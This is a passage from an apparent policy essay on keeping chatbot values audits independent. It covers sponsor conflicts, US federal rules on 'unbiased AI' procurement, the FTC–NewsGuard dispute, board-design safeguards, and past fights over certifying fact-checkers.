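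OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the answers. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also arranged to withhold the answers to 50 problems for independent checks, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI's earlier test used a different selection of problems and probably more computing power. But with a better contract, readers would have had to take much less on trust.

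Mathematicians who doubted a score could write new problems and check the solutions. That wouldn't settle doubts about a test of how an AI handles abortion, because a rival test that gave a lower score would seem to reflect a different opinion about fairness. Ownership might also let the sponsor block a revised edition or refuse permission to test a competitor. Any sponsor of a values test should therefore disclose its funding from the first day and agree in writing to have no access to the held-back items and no say over who may use the test.

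### Who could end this auditor's work next year?

To judge an auditor's independence, readers can ask who could end its work next year, and over which finding. This question covers money, access and ownership, and it also applies to unpaid auditors. It is more useful than a statement that the auditor is "independent", which gives readers very little information, and few of them will see the auditor's contract.

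| Auditor | Who could end the work | Over which finding |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic, by not renewing the contract | That Anthropic broke a safety commitment while preparing to sell shares to the public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by withdrawing access; METR's donors, more slowly | For Anthropic, one that exposes how it trains its models; for some donors, that loss of control is not a serious risk |
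| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, when the trust needs more money | A ruling that would be expensive to apply to millions of posts |
| Forum AI | The AI companies and other customers that subscribe | A very low score for a large customer |
| An auditor in a pooled fund | The assignment committee, or a legislature that repeals the levy | One that offends whoever appoints the committee or holds a majority |

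Every auditor has somebody who could end its work, and an auditor nobody could remove would also be a problem. An auditor's independence depends on whether that person or body has a stake in the result. In an audit of chatbots on abortion, an auditor who needs the developer to renew its contract is in a weak position, and one who needs a renewed grant from a government with strong views on abortion may be in a weaker one. An auditor with a fixed five-year term and no right to reappointment has much less to fear from either.

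If a developer could dismiss its auditor over a bad result, a good result deserves some suspicion, even if the auditor is honest. A bad result deserves more trust than usual, because the auditor took a risk by publishing it. That risk makes METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold more convincing, although readers still can't see most of the evidence behind it.

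## Guarding the audit against parties, governments and like-minded evaluators

An auditor with secure funding can still come under political pressure. The United States is a useful case because its government buys chatbots for its staff and has set rules on how neutral they must be.

### Federal rules on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies two principles to the language models federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user has asked for them or can easily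 find out about them. That exception is fairly generous, since a developer that published slanted instructions to its chatbot might satisfy it.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order, which gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Opponents of DEI programmes would probably find the example fair, while supporters would say the order had already taken a side.

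In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent agencies a memo explaining how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) restates the principle but leaves out the example. Each agency decides for itself whether a model complies, mainly by reading what the vendor sends. It must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guides, and a way for staff to report answers that break the principles.

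An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, as did the test Anthropic had published a month earlier. An agency could therefore accept a developer's own even-handedness score as the evidence that its model complies, with no outside auditor involved. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

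Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took two rounds of public comment on its contract terms. The drafts barred contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version issued around 1 October dropped that ban and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first.

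The issued clause requires less of vendors than the drafts did, but it gives the government more freedom to suspend models. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, while the issued clause lets an agency do so at any time. The government may also run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, which they can hardly do unless they measured bias before the change.

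On 20 October John Tenaglia, who oversees the Pentagon's contracting policy, told its buyers that compliance with the White House rules was mandatory. His memo supplies standard wording for solicitations and contracts, and each part of the department can adapt that wording to the risk of the purchase. OMB had exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

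| Document | Who judges compliance | On what evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Each agency that buys a model | The vendor's documents, which may include its own bias tests | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA clause, effective 19 October 2026 | The government as customer | Its own automated tests, and documents on request | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order |
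| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | The part of the department that buys the model | Documents the vendor submits with its proposal | Enforcement under the contract, following OMB's rule on termination |

None of the three seems to require a third-party audit, a published test or a pass mark. An agency could ask two chatbots 500 questions about abortion, keep the answers private and suspend one of the chatbots. Its vendor might never learn whether the agency had found a slant, disliked an accurate answer or preferred a cheaper product.

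### A customer's choice or a rule about speech

The government has a good case as a buyer. Taxpayers of every party pay for these models, and a civil servant who asks for a summary of research on immigration and wages may not notice if it is slanted. The executive order also cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which few people would defend as accurate. OMB's demands are fairly light. Vought tells agencies to avoid asking for sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. The memo doesn't cover regulation of AI outside government, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers.

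The free-speech objection is that "ideological" has no agreed meaning, so whoever applies the word decides what it covers. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias. But she worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for officials to refuse to work with companies whose content they dislike. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thinks an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though much less easily than under the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

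US courts have dealt with similar disputes partly by asking how far a condition reaches. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for AIDS funding, because the condition also governed what they said outside the funded programme. Under that reasoning, a rule about the chatbots civil servants use is probably permissible. But GSA's clause extends to how contractors train their models, and developers generally sell the same model to everyone. A company could easily give federal users their own system prompt, but retraining the model to pass a federal test would also change the answers the public gets.

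Either party could also use the wording to its advantage. A later administration could decide that doubts about climate policy, or support for a fifteen-week abortion limit, were unsolicited ideological content. People who would object to that have a reason to want the tests published and written outside the agency, whoever is president now.

### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

A government can also put pressure on the auditor. NewsGuard, founded by Steven Brill and L. Gordon Crovitz, rates the reliability of more than 35,000 news sources and other publishers. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their ads off unreliable sites. NewsGuard also audits chatbots by testing how often they repeat false claims about the news. In August 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. It licenses its database of false claims to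 companies, so it has some commercial interest in alarming results.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered NewsGuard's methods, ratings, customers and finances since 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand. In February it sued, represented by the free-speech group FIRE (2026), which argued that the First Amendment protects the ratings as journalism.

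In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gives the government's side. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to boycott publishers by using shared lists of unsuitable sites. It had 17 demands still outstanding, including one to NewsGuard. Ferguson argued that NewsGuard's speech could not explain why it received a demand, since the other recipients had not published the same things. FTC staff had narrowed the demand, NewsGuard faced no fine, and it had not claimed to have changed anything it published. Competition law forbids some group boycotts, whatever their political motive, so the subject of the investigation was legitimate.

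NewsGuard's main evidence of retaliation was Ferguson's past statements about the company. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard replied that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. It also said that complying had cost more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the dispute alongside the administration's legal fights with the Associated Press, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. Those fights make retaliation more plausible but don't prove it in this case.

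Ferguson himself wrote the decision rejecting NewsGuard's petition. This wasn't irregular, because FTC rules send such petitions to the Commission, but an auditor can't expect much protection from appealing to the official it accuses.

On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand, saying it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Under the settlement, the groups may no longer direct clients' advertising according to views about the accuracy of news or journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks. A condition on the merger of two other advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, had already effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard argued that the settlement had widened the retaliation by cutting off more potential customers.

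A district judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes the lawyer as saying, in reply to the government's case, that the First Amendment restrains governments and protects private actors. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

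The settlement is the hardest part of the FTC's case to explain as competition policy. The FTC could have prevented a boycott by barring the agencies from agreeing with one another on a list, but the settlement also stops an agency acting alone from favouring publishers it considers accurate. Advertisers can still ask for NewsGuard's ratings, which limits the damage.

In a similar case in August 2025, a district judge blocked an FTC demand for records from Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, after finding that "retaliatory animus" was the decisive cause of the demand, as R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* recounts. In October a divided appeals panel refused to suspend that ruling while the FTC appealed, U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. NewsGuard would still have to prove its own claim. One of the main precedents it can rely on protected a conservative group, the National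 Rifle Association, after a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court unanimously held in that 2024 case that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

The dispute shows how officials could do a lot of damage to chatbot auditors by demanding years of records or making customers nervous, without asking anyone to change a score. An auditor that tests chatbots' answers about abortion could anger either party, so it needs money set aside for lawyers and enough separate customers or donors to survive losing a few. A pooled fund for auditors could hold a legal reserve, which would help small auditors most.

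### Evaluators who already agree

Even without outside pressure, auditors who trained in the same places, have the same friends and worry about the same harms tend to miss the same problems.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter calling for AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman points to people who have moved between the forum's members, AI companies and their funders. One METR board member, for instance, had been a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of Guidelight had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and had directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism,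 a movement whose donors often prioritise preventing AI catastrophes.

Bak-Coleman is hardly neutral either, and dismisses the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim. Overlapping careers are also normal in a young field, and they can't show that a particular finding was wrong. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and people who share a concern about catastrophe may still disagree about abortion. But the overlap makes it more likely that all twelve would miss the same thing.

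An evaluator's outlook affects what an audit covers as well as how it scores a system. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessors could neglect the harms that most affect people. It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An honest auditor who followed that law exactly could still have missed what mattered to job applicants. The centre is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, although Bak-Coleman names it as an exception to the pattern. It works on subjects such as privacy and free expression, so its list of neglected harms will reflect those interests.

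Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leave the solution to further research. The usual remedies for financial conflicts work less well for these. An auditor who owns shares in Anthropic can disclose them, sell them or leave the case to a colleague, but auditors can't simply give up their views on abortion, and if everyone with a view stepped aside, hardly anyone would be left. Auditors also may not know how much their views affect their scoring, just as most of the forensic experts thought that other people were the biased ones.

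In the meantime, Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to state their value choices openly and to keep a record linking each finding to the evidence and decisions behind it. They would also have lawmakers, rather than auditors, decide which risks need outside assessment. This would stop a like-minded profession from setting its own agenda, but it would give politicians more influence. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the agenda. They argue that evaluators pay too much attention to catastrophes and too little to everyday uses of AI, and two of them organise a project that tests AI in everyday use.

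Adding more like-minded auditors can make their shared lean harder to see. Suppose each auditor's fairness score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and all the scores also lean 8 points in the same direction compared with those of a politically balanced group. If 25 auditors average their scores, the random error falls to 2 points but the lean is still 8. Readers would see a precise result from 25 auditors and trust it more than they should.

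### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

A party-balanced board keeps one party from using an audit against the other, but it can deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats, of which no party may hold more than three, and most actions need four votes. Ann Ravel, a Democratic member, reported in 2017 that commissioners had deadlocked on about 3% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and 30% in 2016. Deadlock favours the accused, because a case that can't get four votes normally goes no further.

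A board for chatbot audits would have to decide in advance what a tie means. If a chatbot passes unless four of six members object, three members who like its answers on abortion can protect it. If it fails unless four approve, any three members can fail every chatbot. The board could avoid this by publishing the findings of both halves without a joint verdict, though a government buyer that needs a yes or no would then have to decide for itself.

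Balance also depends on who fills the seats. By May 2025 the FEC had only three members, one too few to act. At the FTC, no more than three of the five commissioners may come from the same party, but Trump dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. The order rejecting NewsGuard's petition therefore came from a commission of two Republicans.

Supermajority rules stop a narrow majority from rewriting the standard. On a nine-member board where one camp has five seats, a simple-majority rule would let that camp redefine a fair answer on abortion by itself. If changes needed six votes, the camp would have to persuade one opponent, or two if changes needed seven. The drawback is that the rule also protects bad standards. With a threshold of six, any four members could keep a slanted rubric in place indefinitely. It would be sensible to require the same supermajority to adopt a rubric, and to let every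 rubric expire after a few years unless the board renews it.

Fixed terms make it harder to punish members for an unwelcome result, and staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing the whole board at once. Longer terms reduce the share of seats one president can fill. If seats come up at an even rate and each term lasts L years, a president who serves four years fills about 4/L of them. That is two-thirds of the board with six-year terms, as at the FEC, and two governors out of seven with 14-year terms, as at the Federal Reserve. Any term of eight years or less lets a president fill at least half the seats in one presidential term. But long terms also keep weak members in place, and someone appointed in 2026 may know little about the chatbots of 2040. Terms also protect members only if the law limits dismissal and the courts enforce it. The FTC's two Democratic commissioners lost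 their jobs despite having seven-year terms.

An easier safeguard is for auditors to answer their own test questions before they score anyone else's answers, and publish the results. Readers would then know if nine of the ten people grading essays on an abortion ban opposed it. This would reveal imbalance, but it wouldn't make anyone less biased and could make them more so. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to disclose a financial conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't have to. Disclosure can also expose auditors to harassment or give a hostile official a list of people to investigate. Publishing only totals for the whole panel would provide most of the benefit with less of that risk.

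Selecting panels at random stops an administrator from choosing people for a particular verdict, but it can't correct a one-sided pool. If 80% of qualified evaluators share an outlook, a random panel of nine has about a 13% chance of including nobody from the other 20%, and only about a 2% chance that they form a majority. Drawing equal numbers at random from each camp would fix this, but someone would have to define the camps and check who belongs to each. Random panels also lose some experience each time the members change, so the auditor needs permanent staff to run the models and train new scorers, and those staff could become influential.

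Several rival auditors can keep one group's idea of fairness from becoming the official one, but only to the extent that they differ. If twelve auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as that of 1.8 independent auditors, because 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. Two auditors with opposing outlooks could be more useful than a dozen from one network. Using several auditors adds fees, and it also lets each party quote the auditor it prefers and a developer advertise its most favorable score. To limit this selective quoting, the auditors could all score the same set of answers and publish their results in a single report.

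Opponents can also fund an audit jointly. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee handles the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and each other. A pro-life foundation and a pro-choice foundation could pay for an abortion audit on similar terms. Neither could then easily dismiss the result as its opponent's propaganda, although either could end the arrangement by withdrawing.

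For contested value questions, rival auditors scoring the same answers seem better than a single balanced board, because the auditors can disagree without blocking publication. The other safeguards are still useful inside each auditor's organisation. A board is harder to avoid when someone has to make one binding decision, such as whether an agency may buy a model.

### Signs of capture that an outsider can check

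Outsiders rarely see how auditors reach their decisions, but they can compare the published rules, dates and results. Every sign in this table can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers mainly topics that one side complains about | Compare the topics with the issues that each party's voters call most important | The other side sent in few suggestions |
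| The auditor changes a rule after an awkward result | Compare dated versions of the scoring plan with the date of the result | The auditor found a real mistake, and rescored every model |
| Corrections keep helping the same side | Count them over several years | That side looks harder for errors |
| "Neutral" prompts use one camp's vocabulary | Ask people from both camps to mark loaded words | The word is the legal or medical term |
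| The same conduct gets different verdicts | Find pairs where a model refused one side, and see whether the verdict depends on which side it was | The two requests differed in some other way |
| Staff leave soon after an election | Compare departures with the dates when terms ended | Their contracts had expired |
| Some audits never appear | Compare the register of planned audits with the published reports | The developer withdrew the model |

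Counting which side an auditor's mistakes help makes it easier to tell a pattern from bad luck. If the mistakes are equally likely to help either side, ten corrections will split 9–1 or 10–0 about 2% of the time. They will split 7–3 or wider about 34% of the time, so a 7–3 split is poor grounds for an accusation. Rule changes after awkward results look suspicious after fewer cases, especially if the auditor applies the new rule only to the model that produced the result.

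Even a fair agency would probably suspend more left-leaning models than right-leaning ones, because most audits find more left-leaning answers. Comparing how the agency treats models that lean equally far in opposite directions, on questions that both sides helped to write, is a better check for bias than counting suspensions. People outside the government can do this for federal purchases only if agencies publish their tests, the models' answers and the reasons for each suspension.

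## What disputes over certifying fact-checkers show

No established body accredits the people who audit chatbots' politics, but fact-checkers have had one for about a decade. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is part of the Poynter Institute, a US non-profit journalism school. It decides which organisations may call themselves signatories of its code, and for years Facebook used that status to limit who could label posts as false. Fact-checkers have an easier job than auditors of values, because most of the claims they check have a ground truth, but people still fought over their certification.

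### How the network certifies its members

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists five principles: non-partisanship, transparency about sources, transparency about funding, transparency about methods, and honest corrections. A signatory must apply the same standard of evidence to every claim, whoever made it, avoid concentrating on one side, and name every funder that provides 5% or more of its revenue. It may not take positions on policies, except in favour of accuracy and transparency. An organisation can't join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work.

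An outside assessor, often a journalism professor, checks each application against 31 criteria and makes a recommendation. An advisory board then decides by majority vote. According to IFCN's *Advisory Board*, 15 members come from signatory organisations, while up to four independent members take part in other decisions but don't vote on applications. Fact-checkers therefore vote on whether to admit competitors, who may want the same grants. The members come from countries as different as Iraq, Argentina and Indonesia, so they are unlikely to share one party's politics, though they may share the assumptions of their profession. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, which IFCN certifies.

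Signatories used to renew every year. Those with five successful renewals now do so every two years.

Readers who think a rating is wrong have to complain to the fact-checker. Under IFCN's *Complaints Policy*, the network is "not an appeals body" and considers only whether a signatory has broken the code. It can respond with a private discussion, a public statement, a suspension or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of the badge. An organisation that loses its badge must wait two years to reapply. This kind of oversight is called accreditation in AI auditing, though fact-checkers usually call it certification or verification.

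### How the badge gained power over what people saw

IFCN launched its code in September 2016 without a process for vetting signatories. In December, Facebook announced that outside fact-checkers would review suspect posts, and made signing the code a minimum condition for taking part. That made signatory status valuable, and IFCN then had to check whether applicants deserved it. It consulted existing signatories and, by its own account, began formal vetting on 17 January 2017 (IFCN, 2021).

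When a partner rated a post "false", Facebook reduced the post's future views by up to 80% and warned people who had shared it. Pages that repeatedly shared false stories could lose reach for everything they posted, along with the right to advertise. Facebook, now called Meta, also paid the fact-checkers.

When a publisher complained, each of the three organisations involved could say that another was responsible. The fact-checker had judged the post, but Facebook had chosen the penalty. Facebook, in turn, deferred to the fact-checker's judgment. IFCN had certified the fact-checker's procedures but did not review individual ratings.

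### The Weekly Standard and ThinkProgress

Conservative media had attacked Facebook's first fact-checking partners as liberal. Alexios Mantzarlis, who then ran IFCN, told the journalism magazine CJR (2018) that Facebook had recommended The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, because the company wanted a politically balanced programme.

The magazine's first application, in the summer of 2017, failed. Legum's *How a right-wing magazine became Facebook's fact checker* quotes the assessor's report on the second application. Legum founded ThinkProgress, the progressive site at the centre of the later dispute, so he is hardly a neutral source, but the quotations are detailed. The assessor, journalism professor Mark Coddington, wrote that nearly all of the magazine's early checks had found liberal claims false or conservative claims true. Its newer checks were reasonably even-handed, but there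 were only ten, too few to tell whether it was choosing claims fairly. Coddington advised IFCN to wait until the magazine had done the usual three months of work.

The board waived the three-month wait and approved the magazine in December 2017. Mantzarlis said it did so partly because of a misunderstanding in IFCN's communications with the magazine, and partly because the magazine had made many of the required changes. He rejected the suggestion of favouritism, pointing out that the board included two American fact-checkers whom the magazine had criticised for years. Facebook denied forcing the decision.

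In September 2018 ThinkProgress claimed in a headline that "Brett Kavanaugh said he would kill Roe v. Wade last week". Kavanaugh was then a Supreme Court nominee, and Roe was the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion. The article combined two of his statements. At his confirmation hearing he had endorsed a legal test from the Glucksberg case, and in 2017 he had said that this test was inconsistent with Roe. The Weekly Standard rated the article false because Kavanaugh had never said that he would overturn Roe.

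ThinkProgress complained to Facebook, which told it to contact the magazine that had fact-checked the article. The magazine offered to withdraw the rating if ThinkProgress changed the headline, but ThinkProgress refused. Under Facebook's rule for conflicting verdicts, if a second partner had rated the article true, Facebook would have stopped demoting it and shown readers both explanations, according to Nieman Lab's *With liberal and conservative outlets fighting, Facebook’s fact-checking program shows more cracks* (2018). No partner appears to have done so.

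The rating stood, but in October Facebook gave its partners a milder option, "false headline", which reduced a post's reach less. Poynter (2018) reported that Facebook would not say by how much. The article drew about three times the traffic of an average ThinkProgress story, so the dispute may have helped it more than the rating hurt it.

Opinions about the verdict didn't divide neatly by party. ThinkProgress' *Facebook’s idea of ‘fact-checking’* called the rating censorship and argued that "say" can mean "indicate." Nieman Lab's article agreed with the magazine about the headline but objected to giving one news outlet this kind of power over another. Slate's William Saletan pointed out that ThinkProgress had insisted on literal readings when defending Democrats.

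*America's always-on partisan goggles* (2018), an IFCN newsletter published by Poynter, describes the underlying problem as a tension between literal and contextual reading. A fact-checker can choose either reading and still meet every criterion in the code. Kavanaugh voted to overturn Roe in 2022, so the article's legal analysis was sound, but that doesn't settle whether he had "said" he would four years earlier.

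### Live Action's abortion videos

In August 2019 Facebook told the pro-life group Live Action that fact-checkers had rated two of its videos false. Both claimed that abortion is never medically necessary. The rating came from Health Feedback, an arm of Science Feedback, which is an IFCN signatory. Its reviewers listed conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that can threaten a woman's life before the fetus can survive outside the womb. BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook also reduced the reach of Live Action's whole page for repeatedly sharing false news.

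On 11 September 2019, four Republican senators wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain. Two of the doctors who had worked on the fact-check had ties to abortion-rights groups, one as a board member and the other as a fellow. The senators quoted the IFCN code's ban on advocacy and demanded an external audit of Facebook, with access to its documents and staff (the full letter is in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senators Hawley, Cruz, Cramer, and Braun Blast Facebook for Censoring Pro-Life Content*, 2019).

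Facebook removed the fact-check the same day, before anyone had investigated it. Eight days later Senator Hawley said that Zuckerberg had admitted there was "clearly bias". According to Daily Maverick, a Facebook spokesman told reporters that Zuckerberg was referring to the fact-checking process, which included outside partners, and not to Facebook itself.

IFCN (2019) announced that it would question Science Feedback and have its staff and board review the answers. It also hired an outside assessor, Sarphan Uzunoglu, a journalism professor in Lebanon who had never taken a side on abortion. About two weeks later IFCN ruled that the check's conclusion was accurate and that the choice of claim showed no systemic bias. But it also ruled that Science Feedback "fell short" of the required standards by not telling readers about the two doctors' positions in advocacy groups. IFCN said it would notify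 Science Feedback of this failure and announced no other sanction.

The finding of no systemic bias relied on a review of Science Feedback's ten most recent checks, the same number Coddington had considered too few for The Weekly Standard. Coddington had the better argument, because a fact-checker that took 70% of its targets from one side would still show a split of 7–3 or closer in about 62% of samples of ten.

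Neither side was satisfied. Live Action's president called it "farcical" that someone without medical credentials had the final word on a medical claim (Live Action, 2019). In *Facebook seemingly caves to right-wing pressure on anti-abortion misinformation*, Kann (2019) had already criticised Facebook for removing the check. The Office of Representative Biggs, a Republican, later published an account that mentions that the check "fell short" but omits that IFCN had found it accurate.

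Live Action first objected to doctors who held views on abortion, and then to an assessor who wasn't a doctor. It would be hard to find someone who avoided both objections, because most specialists in dangerous pregnancies probably have an opinion about abortion.

The dispute was about the definition of abortion as well as the medical facts. Science Feedback cites the main US association of obstetricians, which holds that abortion can "without question" be medically necessary. A smaller association of pro-life obstetricians replied that the fact-checkers had counted any procedure that ends a pregnancy as an abortion. The smaller association counts only procedures intended to kill the fetus, so it does not consider ending a pregnancy early to save the woman an abortion, even when the fetus can't survive. Two doctors could therefore agree on how to treat a patient and disagree about whether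 Live Action's claim was true. Medical credentials would not have helped the assessor choose between the definitions.

### RMIT FactLab and the Voice referendum

Australians voted on whether to put an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, into their constitution on 14 October 2023. The proposal came from the Uluru Statement from the Heart, which Indigenous delegates had issued in 2017 and which supporters describe as one page long. Peta Credlin, a presenter on Sky News Australia, said it was 26 pages. RMIT FactLab, a fact-checking unit at a Melbourne university, rated this false. The 26 pages were in a file that a government agency had released under freedom of information law, and included the one-page statement and background material. As with "said" and "abortion", the verdict depended partly on a definition, here of where the statement ended.

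Sky News and an opposition senator, James Paterson, accused FactLab of favouring the Yes campaign. FactLab's IFCN certificate had also expired on 2 December 2022. Meta required its partners to hold a valid certificate, but FactLab had continued to rate posts for almost nine months without one. Meta suspended it on 29 August, 46 days before the vote. Morgan reports in *Meta suspends fact-checker ahead of voice referendum* that the company cited the expired certificate, the nature of the allegations and the approaching referendum. RMIT replied that the renewal was under way and that IFCN had confirmed its work met the code.

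In September, Sky's lawyers demanded that FactLab retract its verdicts on the channel's content and repay lost revenue. They listed at least five fact-checks, four of them about the referendum (Elsworth 2023, *Checking the facts on the checker*).

IFCN had a backlog of applications. Poynter (2023) announced that the network would accept no new ones from 1 October until mid-January so that it could deal with those it already had, including renewals. FactLab's published renewal application has answers dated 6 October, so the network may not have caused all of the delay. The new badge in IFCN's *RMIT FactLab* (2023) is dated 3 November, 20 days after voters rejected the Voice, so the clearance came too late for FactLab to rate anything on Facebook during the last weeks of the campaign.

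Even after the certificate was restored, Meta required FactLab's staff to complete training before it would reinstate the partnership, Campus Review reported. FactLab's director, Russell Skelton, said the renewal vindicated the unit's standards, but its critics weren't persuaded, and the public broadcaster ABC later ended its contract with RMIT's fact-checkers (an article on Senator Paterson's site covers both). Credlin had already called the affair a "sinister use of so-called fact-checking" (Elsworth, 2023, *Sinister*). Much of the coverage came from newspapers owned by News Corp, which also owns Sky News Australia.

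Times Higher Education's *Fact-checker suspension ‘reflects mistrust’ of universities* (2023) connects the suspension with Australian universities' public support for a Yes vote. An Australian philosopher told the magazine that such things can happen when universities take sides. The host university's position was enough to make FactLab's critics suspicious, whether or not they could show that the university had influenced a rating.

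### How reliable and how slanted fact-checkers are

We can't estimate how often fact-checkers are wrong from three famous disputes, because nobody writes about the ratings that cause no trouble. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two outlets overlapped on only about one in ten statements. Where they overlapped, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those PolitiFact calls "half true".

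*"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) found more agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. Of 749 claims that both had checked, 521 (70%) received the same rating, and after allowing for small differences between the two scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. One conflict in 749 is excellent if people only want to know whether a claim is broadly true, but the 30% of claims with different ratings also matter if the difference between "false" and a slightly milder rating decides how many people see a post.

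Both studies cover only the claims that two outlets both chose to check. The 749 matches account for roughly 7% of the 22,349 articles that Lee and colleagues collected. A fact-checker that examined only one party's worst statements could still agree with other fact-checkers about every one of them.

*Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers with the public on 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans saw only headlines and opening sentences. The professionals were unanimous about only half of the articles, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.62. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' ratings about as well as those ratings matched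 one another.

This is encouraging for auditors who want to use balanced panels. But the participants had little reason to cheat, since their answers didn't affect what anyone saw on Facebook, and most of the articles contained checkable claims. The study doesn't show that a balanced crowd can find the fair answer about a fifteen-week abortion limit.

Researchers have mostly found that Republicans get flagged more. Mosleh and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active before the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag at 4.4 times the rate of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups, or only Republicans, judged the sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied X's Community Notes, where the bridging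 algorithm requires support from raters who usually disagree. Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

Such ratios can't prove bias by themselves. Suppose supporters of two parties each write 10,000 posts, of which 600 from the first party and 300 from the second are false. A fact-checker that catches half of the false posts on each side, and never flags a true one, will flag 300 and 150. It flags the first party twice as often even though it treats both sides the same. Another fact-checker catches half of the first party's false posts and all of the second's. It flags 300 from each, which looks balanced, but a false post from the second party is twice as likely to be flagged.

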